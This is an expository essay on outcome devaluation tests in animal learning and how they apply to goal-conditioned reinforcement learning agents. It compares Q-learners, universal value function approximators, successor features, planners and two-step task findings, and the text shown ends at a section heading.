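# Devaluing an outcome through the goal input of a trained agent: what the test shows

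## Outcome devaluation and agents that take a goal as input

Outcome devaluation is an experimental test of whether an agent acts for the sake of an outcome. The experimenter trains the agent to work for an outcome, makes that outcome worthless, and then checks whether the agent still works for it. Psychologists developed the procedure with rats that pressed levers for food. It is now a standard way to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit. In goal-directed behaviour, an animal chooses an action because of the outcome it expects and that outcome's present value, whereas in habit the situation triggers the response regardless of what the outcome is now worth.

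A similar manipulation is possible with some artificial agents. These networks receive both an observation of the world and a goal input that specifies what to achieve. The goal input can be a target state, a list of numbers giving the value of each kind of outcome, or an instruction in words. By changing it, an experimenter can make an outcome worthless to the agent without further training. If the agent then stops working for that outcome, it has done what a goal-directed rat does. How much this shows depends on why the animal experiment is designed the way it is and on what "goal-directed" means.

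### Two actions, two outcomes

The experiment grew out of a dispute about what an animal learns when it is trained to press a lever for food. Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a link between a stimulus and a response, but that the animal learns nothing about the reward itself. Edward Tolman held that the animal learns that the action leads to the outcome. Drummond and Niv explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* that the two accounts make opposite predictions. If Tolman is right, a rat should press less once it no longer wants the food, but if Thorndike is right, it should keep pressing, because losing the taste for a food leaves the link between stimulus and response intact.

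The most informative version of the test uses two actions that earn two different outcomes. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* contains a typical protocol:

1. Rats learn two actions, one of which earns grain pellets and the other sucrose pellets.
2. The day after the last training session, each rat spends an hour in a separate feeding cage with 15 grams of one of the two foods. It eats freely, and its appetite for that particular food drops.
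3. Immediately afterwards the rat goes back to the training chamber for ten minutes. Both actions are available and neither earns anything. Psychologists call this an extinction test.
4. The rat then returns to the feeding cage with ten grams of each food for ten minutes, and the experimenters measure how much of each it eats.

The experimenters later repeat the test with the other food devalued. A rat under goal-directed control should do less of the action that used to earn the food it has just eaten, and keep performing the other action.

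The rat is fed away from the training chamber so that it never experiences the action followed by an unwanted pellet. If it did, the bad result could weaken the response directly, and Thorndike's account would also predict a drop in responding. Because the feeding is separate, the rat has to combine two things it learned on different occasions: which action earns grain, and that it no longer wants grain. Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, describes goal-directed control as the ability to integrate the relation between action and outcome with the outcome's altered value.

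The second action controls for other reasons a rat might press less after an hour of eating. A full animal may be sluggish or less aroused, and any animal presses less once the pellets stop coming. These effects reduce both actions, so a drop in only one points to the outcome that action used to earn. Experiments with a single rewarded action need a different control. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained mice to press for a drink of one flavour. They let the mice fill up on that flavour before one test. Before a test on another day, they let the mice fill up on a flavour they had never worked for, which made them equally full but left the earned flavour desirable.

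Withholding the outcome prevents relearning during the test. *Stimulus control of habits* (Turner and Balleine, 2023) reports an experiment in which this changed the result. The experimenters trained 20 rats on two levers that earned the same sucrose pellet, with a sound-and-light signal to indicate which lever was paying. Half the rats then received injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after eating the pellets, and came to avoid the pellets. In the extinction test, where presses earned no pellets, these rats pressed as much as the controls and still favoured the lever that matched the signal. In a further test where presses did deliver pellets, they pressed less than the controls. An experimenter who had run only the second test would have concluded that the rats' pressing was goal-directed, even though the extinction test showed no sensitivity to devaluation.

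The final consumption check tests whether the devaluation worked. An animal that still wants the food will probably keep earning it, and its persistence may look like habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that this has happened in experiments on people.

### Overtraining

Whether a rat passes the devaluation test depends on how long it has trained. Adams (1982) found that lever pressing is sensitive to devaluation after moderate training but insensitive after much more training. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that a long series of later studies replicated this result. Drummond and Niv give four daily sessions as an example of short training and fifteen as an example of extensive training. The same rat, pressing the same lever for the same food, can thus shift from the goal-directed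 behavior Tolman described to the stimulus-response habit Thorndike described.

Manusky and colleagues reproduced the effect in 27 mice. After the same early training, one group had two days on the final reward schedule and the other had seven. The briefly trained mice pressed less on the day they had filled up on the flavour they worked for, while the overtrained mice pressed about equally on both days. The experimenters also reversed the contingency (the relation between action and outcome), so that the drink arrived by itself every 20 seconds and any press delayed it by resetting the timer. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others under this rule and so earned fewer drinks.

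Brain lesion studies reviewed by Drummond and Niv suggest that two separate systems are involved. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum made extensively trained rats sensitive to devaluation again, while damage to the prelimbic cortex made moderately trained rats insensitive to it.

But the overtraining effect is not universal. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that some animal studies have failed to replicate it, and *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites many studies in which actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol for at least 100 sessions still pressed the alcohol lever less if they had drunk alcohol beforehand, although individual animals varied.

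Training with two actions and two outcomes seems especially good at keeping behaviour goal-directed. Drummond and Niv suggest two possible reasons. Splitting practice between two levers halves the experience with each, so habits form more slowly. Also, when two actions have been about equally rewarding, past reward gives the animal little basis for choosing between them, which may push it to consider the outcome of each. So the design that gives the clearest evidence of goal-directed control may also help to produce it. Turner and Balleine's rats, however, had two levers but only one kind of pellet, and they did form habits.

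The result of a devaluation test applies to an action rather than to a whole animal. Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain for food, and tested them when sated. According to Drummond and Niv, the rats kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. Sensitivity to devaluation is a positive sign of goal-directed control in animals, and it is better evidence than insensitivity. Turner and Balleine warn that calling a response habitual because devaluation had no effect amounts to affirming the null hypothesis, since a confused animal, or one whose goal-directed system is impaired, would give the same result.

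### Stored values and world models

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward, offers a computational account of the two kinds of behaviour. A model-free learner keeps a running estimate of how much reward follows each action in each state. After every action, it computes a prediction error, which is the reward received plus the estimated value of the new state, minus the stored value, and moves the stored value a little in the direction of the error. A model-based learner instead keeps a world model, which predicts the state that follows each action in each state and the reward available in each state. When it has to choose, it works out the value of an action by simulating what the action would lead to.

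A small example shows why devaluation separates the model-based learner from the model-free one. Suppose one lever delivers grain and another delivers sucrose, each on one press in ten, and each food is worth 1. If we ignore later rewards, both learners value each lever at 0.1. If the grain then becomes worthless, the model-based learner multiplies the chance of grain by its new worth, zero, and avoids the grain lever from its first choice onward. The model-free learner has stored only the product, 0.1, without the chance and worth that produced it. In an extinction test, no press delivers food, so its values for both levers fall at the same rate and it shows no preference between them. If the levers still deliver food, the sucrose lever keeps its value but the grain lever loses value, and after enough presses the model-free learner abandons the grain lever too.

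Drummond and Niv make the general point that a stored value is a sum of expected future rewards, and the learner cannot remove the part that a change has made obsolete. It can only collect new experience. Stored values make choosing fast because the learner just picks the action with the highest value, whereas simulating long sequences of actions takes time and accumulates errors.

### Three meanings of "goal-directed"

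The definition behind the animal experiments comes from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues. In the version by Heyes and Dickinson that *GOALIATH* summarizes, a behaviour is a goal-directed action if it meets a belief criterion and a desire criterion. The agent must show that it knows how its actions relate to the outcome and that it wants the outcome.

Devaluation changes the animal's desire for the outcome without changing the relation between action and outcome. A companion test, contingency degradation, changes the relation and leaves the desire alone. As Balleine describes it, the experimenter gives the animal the outcome more and more often without requiring the action, until the outcome is equally likely whether or not the animal acts. The action then no longer causes the outcome, and an animal that is sensitive to this should stop acting. The two tests can give different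 results. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* cites a study in which damage to the insular cortex made rats insensitive to devaluation but not to contingency degradation. With only one of the tests, the experimenters would have called that region either necessary for goal-directed action or irrelevant to it, depending on which test they used.

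Another definition equates goal-directed control with planning, in which an agent compares actions by using a world model to predict their outcomes at the time of choice. Drummond and Niv treat planning as the computational form of Dickinson's idea, and the two are hard to tell apart for a rat in a lever box. But they are different requirements, because Dickinson's criteria concern the information that controls an action, whereas planning is a procedure for choosing one. For example, an agent could store how much grain and sucrose each lever usually brings, and multiply these amounts by the current value of each food. This agent arguably satisfies Dickinson's criteria, since it uses both the relation between action and outcome and the outcome's present value, but it doesn't meet the planning definition because it never simulates the outcomes of its actions.

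The broadest use of "goal-directed" ignores what happens inside the agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing goals to a system is justified when it helps predict the system's behaviour. They call behaviour goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that assuming the system is optimizing that function predicts the behaviour well. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. For each level of success the mouse could have, they construct the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. They then choose the policy that best predicts the mouse's moves and measure how much better it predicts them than random guessing does.

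Random guessing between two directions gives an average log-probability of −0.69. If the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best model reaches −0.50, so the score is 0.19. If the mouse always heads for the cheese, the score is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse with a fixed reflex to turn towards the smell of cheese would also score 0.69. An outcome devaluation test could reveal the reflex, because the mouse would keep running to cheese it no longer wanted. The reflex is therefore fully goal-directed by the predictive measure but a habit by Dickinson's criteria.

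### The goal as an input

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An ordinary policy has no place for a statement of what the agent should want. The training reward shaped the network's parameters, and any preference for grain over sucrose lies somewhere in those parameters. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as a separate argument:

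π_θ(a | s, g)

This is the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s* when the goal input is *g*, for a network with trained parameters *θ*. In a simulated lever box, *g* might be a pair of numbers giving the worth of grain and sucrose. Changing it from (1, 1) to (0, 1) makes grain worthless.

An experimenter could devalue grain by changing either *θ* or *g* in the formula. Changing *θ* requires retraining, in which the experimenter stops rewarding the agent for grain and lets it keep acting, so that the parameters shift as it experiences the new reward. Even a purely model-free learner gives up the grain lever under this treatment. Relearning of this kind can also explain why, in Turner and Balleine's rewarded test, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the controls, though they did not stop. Such a result is little evidence of how the agent was choosing before. Changing *g*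 leaves *θ* as it was. If the network does not learn during the test, any change in its behaviour must come from something that training had already put there. A change of goal input therefore meets the main requirement of an extinction test more strictly than an animal experiment can, since nobody can switch off learning in a rat.

The comparison is also weaker because the network, unlike the rat, may have trained on the test condition. The rat in the two-action experiment was hungry and wanted both foods throughout training. In the test, it faces the levers while full of one food, a situation in which no earlier reward taught it what to do. A goal-conditioned network usually trains on many goals, and it may have received (0, 1) as input thousands of times, with a reward each time for choosing the sucrose lever. It could then pass with one stored response for "both foods are worth something"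 and another for "only sucrose is", much as a person can follow instructions without knowing what they are for.

The three definitions give different answers about such a network. Suppose its goal input alternates at random between "only grain counts" and "only sucrose counts", with a utility of +1 for the food that counts and −1 for the other. If the network always chooses the correct lever, it earns the maximum score of 0.69 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, however it arrives at its choices. If it chooses by looking up a stored response, it does not plan. Dickinson's criteria leave the question open, because correct choices alone do not show whether the network has any knowledge of which lever brings which food. An agent that stops working for an outcome its goal input now marks as worthless may therefore be showing goal-directed control, or it may be following a rule it learned for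 each goal.

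## How changing the goal input changes the choice

An agent can give up a devalued outcome without further learning only if it uses the outcome's current worth when it chooses. That worth can enter the calculation in several places, and a box with two levers is enough to compare them. Pressing the left lever opens a tray holding outcome A, pressing the right lever opens a tray holding outcome B, and the agent takes the outcome on the next step. A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.5. A reward that comes one step later is multiplied by a discount factor of 0.9, so the left lever is worth 0.9 and the right lever 0.45.

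A Q-learner, the standard model-free agent, stores a value Q(s, a) for each action *a* in each situation *s*. In this example, the value is 0.9 for pressing the left lever and 0.45 for pressing the other. If outcome A becomes worthless while learning is switched off, these values don't change, so the agent still presses left.

Even with learning switched on, the agent adjusts slowly. Suppose each update corrects half of the prediction error, and the value of the next situation is discounted by 0.9. On the first trial after the change, the value of taking A from the tray falls from 1 to 0.5, but the value of pressing the lever stays at 0.9 because the agent updated it before taking anything. The lever's value falls to 0.675 after the second press and 0.45 after the third, when it equals the right lever's value. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predictive representations*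 that a change in the worth of a single state can require the agent to relearn many stored values.

### One network for many goals

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) makes the stored value depend on the goal as well as the state. An ordinary value function V(s) estimates the future reward from state *s* for one fixed goal. A universal value function approximator, or UVFA, is a single network that estimates V(s, g), the future reward from *s* when the goal is *g* and the agent pursues it as well as possible. Q(s, a, g) is the corresponding value of taking action *a* first. The goal can be a state, a region or a vector describing a reward function. Changing it alters which events earn reward and when the task ends, but the same actions still lead to the same states.

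In the simplest experiments, the goal is a state. Entering it earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, and every other step earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state three steps from the goal has a value of 0.81, since the first step carries no discount. The value V(s, g) therefore measures how quickly and reliably the agent can get from *s* to *g*.

One way to build such a network is to join the state and the goal into a single long input. The other is to use two networks, one that turns the state into a short vector u(s) and one that turns the goal into a vector v(g) of the same length. The value is then their dot product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results:

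V(s, g) ≈ u(s) · v(g)

Schaul and colleagues trained the two-network version in stages:

1. They laid out known values in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each goal.
2. They factorized the table, finding a short vector for every row and every column whose dot products approximately reproduce the cells.
3. They trained one network to produce the row vector from the state, and the other to produce the column vector from the goal.

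In a maze of four rooms, vectors of three numbers captured much of the table. One number seemed to separate the insides of rooms from their corners, and the other two together seemed to encode which room a state was in. As the experimenters lengthened the vectors, the agent's behaviour stopped improving well before its value estimates did. An agent only needs to rank its actions correctly, so its values can be somewhat wrong without affecting what it does.

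In this design, changing the goal input replaces v(g) but not u(s). In the lever box, the vectors for pressing left and right might be (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9), and the vectors for goals A and B might be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Switching the goal from A to B would then change the left lever's dot product with the goal vector from 0.9 to 0, and the right lever's from 0 to 0.9. The first number in an action's vector need not represent "how much A this action brings" after training, because rotating all the vectors by the same angle would leave every dot product, and so every choice, unchanged.

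A UVFA can also learn directly from reward. The update is the Q-learner's with a goal in every term:

Q(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, g) + α [r_g + γ_g max Q(s′, a′, g)]

Here α is the learning rate, r_g is the reward for this step under goal *g*, γ_g is the discount factor (zero once the agent has reached the goal), and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in the next state *s′*. Schaul and colleagues applied the update to randomly chosen pairs of a past step and a goal. Because all goals share the network's parameters, an update for one goal also shifts the values for others. This sharing lets the network estimate values for goals it never trained on, but it can also make learning unstable.

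A UVFA is still model-free. When the goal input changes from A to B, the network outputs the value it has learned for B, or one interpolated from similar goals, without inferring that A has lost its worth.

### Learning about goals reached by accident

Early in training, an agent with many possible goals will rarely reach the one it is pursuing. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues illustrate this in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) with a string of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until the string matches a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so the agent practically never gets any reward but −1 and has nothing to learn from. A deep Q-network given both the state and the goal could solve the task only up to 13 bits.

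Their solution treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another. If a hockey player shoots and the puck passes to the right of the net, the same shot would have scored with the net further to the right. The procedure, known as relabelling, works as follows:

1. The agent acts for a whole episode in pursuit of some goal.
2. It stores every step together with that goal and the reward earned.
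3. It picks another goal that it did reach, such as the final state of the episode, recalculates each reward as if that had been the goal, and stores the steps again.
4. It trains on a random mixture of the original and relabelled steps.

With relabelling, the same learner solved strings of up to 50 bits. *Soft Hindsight Experience Replay* (2020) lists the four sources of replacement goals used in the original work: the final state of the episode, later states in the episode, any state in the episode, or any state encountered so far in training.

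Relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not what those actions do. It requires a learning rule that can use behaviour aimed at one goal to learn about another, and a way to calculate the reward for any goal.

Relabelling matters for devaluation mainly because it can train an agent extensively on a goal that nobody ever gave it. Suppose an agent in the lever box always has A as its goal but sometimes presses right while exploring. Relabelling turns each of those presses into a success at getting B. If an experimenter later switches the goal to B, the agent may press right at once because it has already been trained to do so for that goal. Tests with held-out goals therefore require the experimenter to exclude those goals from the relabelled data as well as from the commands.

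Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, took the idea further by training an agent to learn about every goal from every step. The agent plays a survival game with 512 possible goals, such as collecting wood or standing next to a particular creature. Copying each step 512 times would be very slow, so they removed the goal from the input and gave the network only the state. The network outputs the value of every action for every goal, and the agent uses the values for its current goal. This ran 264 times faster than relabelling each step with all the goals, and only 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time. The agent did worse on some easy goals, which Matthews and colleagues attribute to the network dividing its capacity among all the goals.

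In this design, changing the goal changes only which part of the network's outputs the agent reads. The same state produces the same activity and outputs before and after the change. The agent's behaviour could still change as promptly as a rat's does after it has eaten its fill of grain.

### Weights on predicted outcomes

Another approach stores how much of each outcome an action will bring, and leaves the worth of the outcomes to be filled in at the time of choice. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the assumption that the reward for a step is a weighted sum:

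r = φ · w

The vector φ records what happened on that step, for example (1, 0) if the agent took A and (0, 1) if it took B. The vector *w* holds the reward weights, the present worth of each outcome. The value of an action is the expected sum of all later rewards, each discounted by how far off it is:

Q(s, a) = E[φ₁ · w + γ φ₂ · w + γ² φ₃ · w + …]

Since *w* is the same in every term, it can move outside the sum:

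Q(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γ φ₂ + γ² φ₃ + …] · w = ψ(s, a) · w

The vector ψ(s, a) holds the action's successor features, which are the discounted amounts of each outcome that the agent can expect after taking the action. An agent can learn ψ with the ordinary value update by replacing the reward with φ.

In the lever box, ψ is (0.9, 0) for the left lever and (0, 0.9) for the right. With weights (1, 0.5), the dot products are 0.9 and 0.45, so the agent presses left. To make A worthless, an experimenter changes the weights to (0, 0.5). The values become 0 and 0.45, and the agent presses right on its first choice, with no learning. Barreto and colleagues compare a change in *w* to the way water and food become more or less desirable as an animal gets thirsty or hungry. This is the kind of agent described earlier, which arguably meets Dickinson's criteria without planning.

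The same weights could instead go into a UVFA as an ordinary input, giving Q(s, a, w). *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa et al., 2018) compares the two designs. A UVFA built from a neural network relies on values changing smoothly as the weights change, while successor features rely on the reward being a weighted sum. If A's weight was always 1 in training, a UVFA could fit all its training data while ignoring that weight, and would then still value the left lever at 0.9 after the experimenter set the weight to 0. An agent with successor features cannot make this mistake because its designer built in the multiplication by the weights, so it only has to learn which lever brings which outcome.

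*Successor Feature Representations* (2021) points out that successor features require the reward to be a linear combination of the features. A fixed weight on the amount of A therefore cannot express that a second helping is worth nothing after the first.

A more serious limit for devaluation is that ψ depends on what the agent does after its first action. Suppose the left tray also holds a third outcome, C, and the agent can take only one of the two. During training C is worth nothing, so the agent always takes A, and ψ for the left lever is 0.9 for A and 0 for C. The experimenter then makes A worthless and C worth 1. Pressing left and taking C would now be worth 0.9, but the dot product gives the left lever a value of 0 because the agent's old policy never took C. The agent therefore presses right, which is worth only 0.45.

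Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing successor features for several policies. The agent evaluates each action under every stored policy with the current weights and takes the action with the highest value. If one of the stored policies took C, the left lever gets its correct value of 0.9. When the predictions are exact, the resulting behaviour is at least as good as every stored policy. Barreto and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best possible behaviour. This limit grows with the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights the agent trained on, and setting an important outcome to zero makes that distance large. In the box with C, if the agent has only its original policy, the limit is about 28 while the actual loss is 0.45, so the limit is too loose to be useful there.

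Storing more policies helps only if they include the right behaviour. Borsa and colleagues describe a traveller who likes coffee and food. One stored policy goes straight to the best coffee and another to the best food. The traveller could also accept a small penalty to explore the city first, and then reach places that serve both quite well. Exploring is better for a traveller who wants both equally, but neither stored policy would go to a place that serves both afterwards, so exploring appears not to be worth the penalty. Borsa and colleagues therefore give the network a description *z* of the policy as an input and calculate ψ(s, a, z) · w. The weights *w* set what outcomes are worth, and *z* sets how the agent is assumed to behave from then on. A UVFA is the special case in which *z* equals *w*, as *Robust Successor Features* (2026) also notes.

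### The goal as a planner's objective

A planner keeps the goal out of its learned parts. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, trained one network to turn an image of a maze into a vector and another to predict the next vector from the current one and an action. Neither network received a goal or a reward. At test time, the planner looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost:

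Cost = Σ ‖ h(s_g) − ẑ_t ‖

Here h(s_g) is the vector for the target state, ẑ_t is the predicted vector after *t* actions, and the bars denote the distance between them. The agent carries out the start of the best plan, then plans again. Changing the target changes one term in the cost function but neither network.

The experimenters also reversed the sign of the cost, so that the planner chose actions to maximize its distance from the state. This made an agent flee from a pursuer with no further training. The planner kept further away than a method that learns to move in any chosen direction. The experimenters left goal-conditioned policies out of this test because such policies are defined only for reaching a state.

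Sobal and colleagues report that planning ran about 100 times slower than the model-free methods. With plenty of good training data, it reached 79.6% of its targets in a maze with two rooms, while the other methods reached 86% to 100%. A planner with an imperfect model can therefore fail after a change of goal even though the goal completely controls its choices.

The table shows what each kind of agent does in the lever box after training with A worth 1, B worth 0.5 and C, where present, worth 0. Learning is off, and each pair of numbers gives the values of the left and right levers.

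| Agent | What training stores | A now worthless | A now worthless, C in the left tray now worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | One value per action | 0.9, 0.45: left | 0.9, 0.45: left, then takes A |
| UVFA | One value per action and goal | 0, 0.45: right, if it learned accurate values for these weights | 0.9, 0.45: left, on the same condition |
| Successor features of one policy | Amount of each outcome per action | 0, 0.45: right | 0, 0.45: right |
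| Planner with an accurate model | Which state follows each action | 0, 0.45: right | 0.9, 0.45: left, then takes C |

Simple devaluation distinguishes the Q-learner from the other agents. Distinguishing successor features from planning requires the more complicated box, and even then a well-trained UVFA may still look the same as a planner.

### What devaluation means for each kind of goal

The animal experiment can be copied most closely with reward weights. The experimenter sets A's weight to zero and leaves B's at 0.5, just as letting a rat eat grain for an hour reduces its appetite for grain but not for sucrose. Any change in the agent's choice must then come from A's lower value.

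The experimenter needs to distinguish a worthless outcome from a harmful one. In one of Borsa and colleagues' tasks, an agent moves around a room containing four types of object, and weights of (1, −1, 0, 0) mean that it should collect the first type, avoid the second and ignore the others. A weight of zero resembles satiety, while a negative weight is closer to the aversion that Turner and Balleine's rats acquired from lithium chloride. An agent that walks around an object weighted −1 has therefore shown avoidance rather than a loss of interest.

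With a single target state, the experimenter cannot devalue A on its own. If the target is A, B already has no value. Replacing A with B removes A's value and gives value to B at once, so the test is a goal swap. A switch to the right lever shows that the agent responds to its new target, but no outcome kept the same value to serve as a comparison.

The alternative is to leave the target blank, for example by filling it with zeros. If training never included a blank target, the network's response to one may mean very little. The zeros may also specify a real target, as they would in Andrychowicz and colleagues' robot experiments, where the goal is a position in space given by three coordinates. Agents trained this way receive −1 for every step before they reach the target, so a value of zero is the best possible value and doesn't mean "worthless". With a discount factor of 0.9, the value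 of a target they can never reach is −10.

Goals that describe a property instead of an exact state can also make the test harder to interpret. As Matthews and colleagues point out, many states can satisfy a goal like "wash up the dishes", and one state can satisfy several goals. One outcome can also be a step towards another. If an experimenter changes the goal from collecting wood to making a stone pickaxe, which requires wood, an agent that keeps collecting wood is doing the right thing, even though the change would appear to have had no effect. Before counting persistence as a failure, the experimenter has to check that the old outcome doesn't help with the new goal.

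An instruction can take any of these forms. "Fetch B" names a new target, so it is a goal swap. "Do not fetch A" forbids the old outcome, which is more like a negative weight. "A is worthless now, but B is worth as much as before" comes closest to setting a single weight to zero, and it leaves the agent to work out which lever to avoid. "Do not press the left lever" names the action, so an agent could obey it without knowing what the lever brings, and it does not count as devaluation. The effect of the word "worthless" on the choice depends on what the network learned to do with such inputs, as with weights fed into a UVFA. A weight in a successor-feature agent, by contrast, has a built-in effect on the calculation.

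## Formal arguments about what passing implies

A well-trained UVFA and a planner can make the same choices in every test that changes only the goal input. Two formal arguments about what passing implies appear to conflict. One is that an agent can pass with only a list of learned responses. The other is that an agent that can pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works.

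### The goal as part of the situation

In reinforcement learning, a goal input is mathematically like any other input, so we can treat the pair (s, g) as a single state. Each action earns some reward and leads to a new pair (s′, g) with the same goal. The goal-conditioned value Q(s, a, g) becomes an ordinary value Q((s, g), a), and the UVFA's update becomes ordinary Q-learning over these pairs. Changing the goal is like moving the agent to a different room. An agent can learn to press the left lever in one room and the right lever in another without predicting the outcome of pressing either one.

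In the two-lever box, an agent needs only a table with two rows to pass the devaluation test. With weights (1, 0.5), it presses left, and with weights (0, 0.5), it presses right. It could fill in the table by trying both levers under each goal and keeping the response that earned more. It would then pass on its first press, with learning switched off and no outcome delivered.

The table has no row for a held-out goal such as (0.2, 0.5), but a network produces some response to any input. If it treats these weights like the most similar ones from training, (0, 0.5), it will press right. That choice is correct, but making it doesn't require the network to predict an outcome.

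Swapping the levers' outcomes distinguishes the table from a planner. Suppose the experimenter rewires the box after training so that the left lever opens the tray with B and the right lever opens the tray with A. The agent sees each lever work once, with its parameters frozen and the weights still at (1, 0.5). A planner that adds these observations to its world model values the left lever at 0.45 and the right at 0.9, so it presses right. The table still pairs these weights with the left lever, so an agent using the table presses left and gets B. If the experimenter then makes A worthless, the planner switches back to the left lever, while the agent using the table presses right and gets the worthless A.

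A planner passes this test only if its world model can take in new observations without retraining, for example by keeping them in memory. The planner that Sobal and colleagues built stores its predictions in trained parameters, so it would keep predicting the old outcomes if those parameters were frozen. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence that an agent does not plan.

An agent that trained with both wirings could also pass the swap by using a larger table with a row for every combination of goal and wiring. Two goals and two wirings need only four rows. But with ten levers, ten outcomes and one target outcome at a time, there are 3,628,800 possible wirings and so 36,288,000 rows. An agent could instead keep a ten-entry record of which lever last opened which tray, and press the lever that last opened the tray with the target outcome. Such an agent uses both the relation between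 action and outcome and the outcome's present value, so it meets Dickinson's criteria. The lookup-table explanation becomes less plausible as the number of combinations grows far beyond what training could have covered.

### Model-free agents that look model-based

Psychologists have met a similar problem with the two-step task, which they use to detect planning from hundreds of trials rather than a single devaluation test. The task is like choosing between two doors. The red door leads to a red room on 70% of trials and to a blue room on the other 30%, and the blue door does the reverse. Each room offers two further options, whose chances of reward drift between 25% and 75%.

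The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose a subject picks the red door, lands in the blue room and gets a reward there. A simple model-free learner credits the red door and tends to pick it again. A planner raises its estimate of the blue room's value, and because the blue door usually leads there, it tends to switch to that door. Researchers therefore check whether a reward's effect on the next choice depends on whether the transition before the reward was common or rare.

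Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated several kinds of agent on this task, running each for ten sessions of 10,000 trials. In the original version, planning brought no advantage. The model-free agent earned a reward on 55.8% of trials and the model-based agent on 55.7%, while random choice earns one on 50%. They then simulated a reduced version that offered more incentive to plan. Each door led to its usual room on 80% of trials, and each room had a single option. One room gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two rates swapped every 50 trials. The model-based agent now earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%. An agent that always chose the door more likely to lead to the better room would earn one on 68%.

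In the reduced version, even the simple model-free agent showed the pattern that researchers take as a sign of planning. When this agent strongly prefers one door, that door is usually the correct one. Correct choices more often lead to a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one. The agent ignores the transition, but it tends to repeat its choice after such trials because it already preferred that door. Akam and colleagues removed the false pattern by adding to the statistical analysis a term for whether the previous choice was correct.

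Two other agents posed a harder problem, because their choices really did depend on the transition. The first, which Akam and colleagues call "reward-as-cue", treats the end of the last trial as a signal for the next one. There are four possible signals, since the agent was in one of two rooms and either got a reward or did not. It learns by ordinary model-free methods which door pays best after each signal, and it ends up with a fixed rule:

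- After a reward in the red room, choose the red door.
- After a reward in the blue room, choose the blue door.
- After no reward in the red room, choose the blue door.
- After no reward in the blue room, choose the red door.

This agent never predicts where a door leads, and it does not change its stored values when the better room changes. Yet it switches doors after a rewarded rare transition, as a planner does. It also earned more than the simple model-free agents. Given the task's probabilities, the fixed rule should earn a reward on about 60% of trials.

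The second agent, "latent-state", assumes that at any given time one of the two rooms is better. It uses rewards from many past trials to estimate which one, and applies a fixed rule linking the better room to a door. Its earnings did not differ significantly from the model-based agent's, and its choices looked very similar. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting models of both agents to the simulated choices, but the differences were small, and real experiments usually have far less data. The reward-as-cue agent was easier to detect because only the most recent trial affected its choices, whereas earlier trials also affect the model-based agent's choices.

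These agents were simple simulated learners and had no goal input. But the signal from the last trial works much like one, because it indicates which room is currently worth reaching. The agent then looks up the door that goes with that room. An agent could learn this lookup table from reward alone, and its behaviour would pass a widely used test of planning.

Akam and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely for most of the human experiments, because participants do only about 200 trials and are told how the task works beforehand. The explanation is more plausible for animals that train for weeks. Akam and colleagues compare the process to a commuter who has worked out the best routes to the office and afterwards only checks whether it is rush hour. The commuter originally planned the routes but now relies on a short list of situations and responses.

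As a remedy, they propose reversing the transitions from time to time, so that the red door starts leading mostly to the blue room. A reward in the red room then no longer indicates a particular door. This is a probabilistic version of swapping the levers. Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues used it with 17 mice over about 230,000 trials in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021). A mouse poked its nose into a top or bottom port, after which a left or right port lit up and sometimes gave water. Both the chances of water and the links between the ports changed about every 60 trials.

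By the end of a block, the mice chose the better port 68% of the time. They adapted somewhat faster when the links reversed (time constant 17.6 trials) than when the rewards did (22.7 trials). A fixed rule for choosing a port from the location of the last reward could not have produced these results. In a version with fixed links, the mice behaved very differently, which suggests that they used another strategy. Even with reversals, a mixture of model-based and model-free control fitted the mice's choices best.

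Reversals make a lookup strategy harder but don't rule it out. Two possible better rooms and two possible sets of links make four conditions, and an agent could still work out which one it is in and store a door for each. When Akam and colleagues proposed the remedy in 2015, they argued that this strategy would require the agent to combine information about where it found rewards and where each door led. A network trained on many reversals could learn to do that. An experimenter would need to test the network on arrangements left out of training to show that it isn't relying on stored responses.

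### Changing rewards and changing transitions

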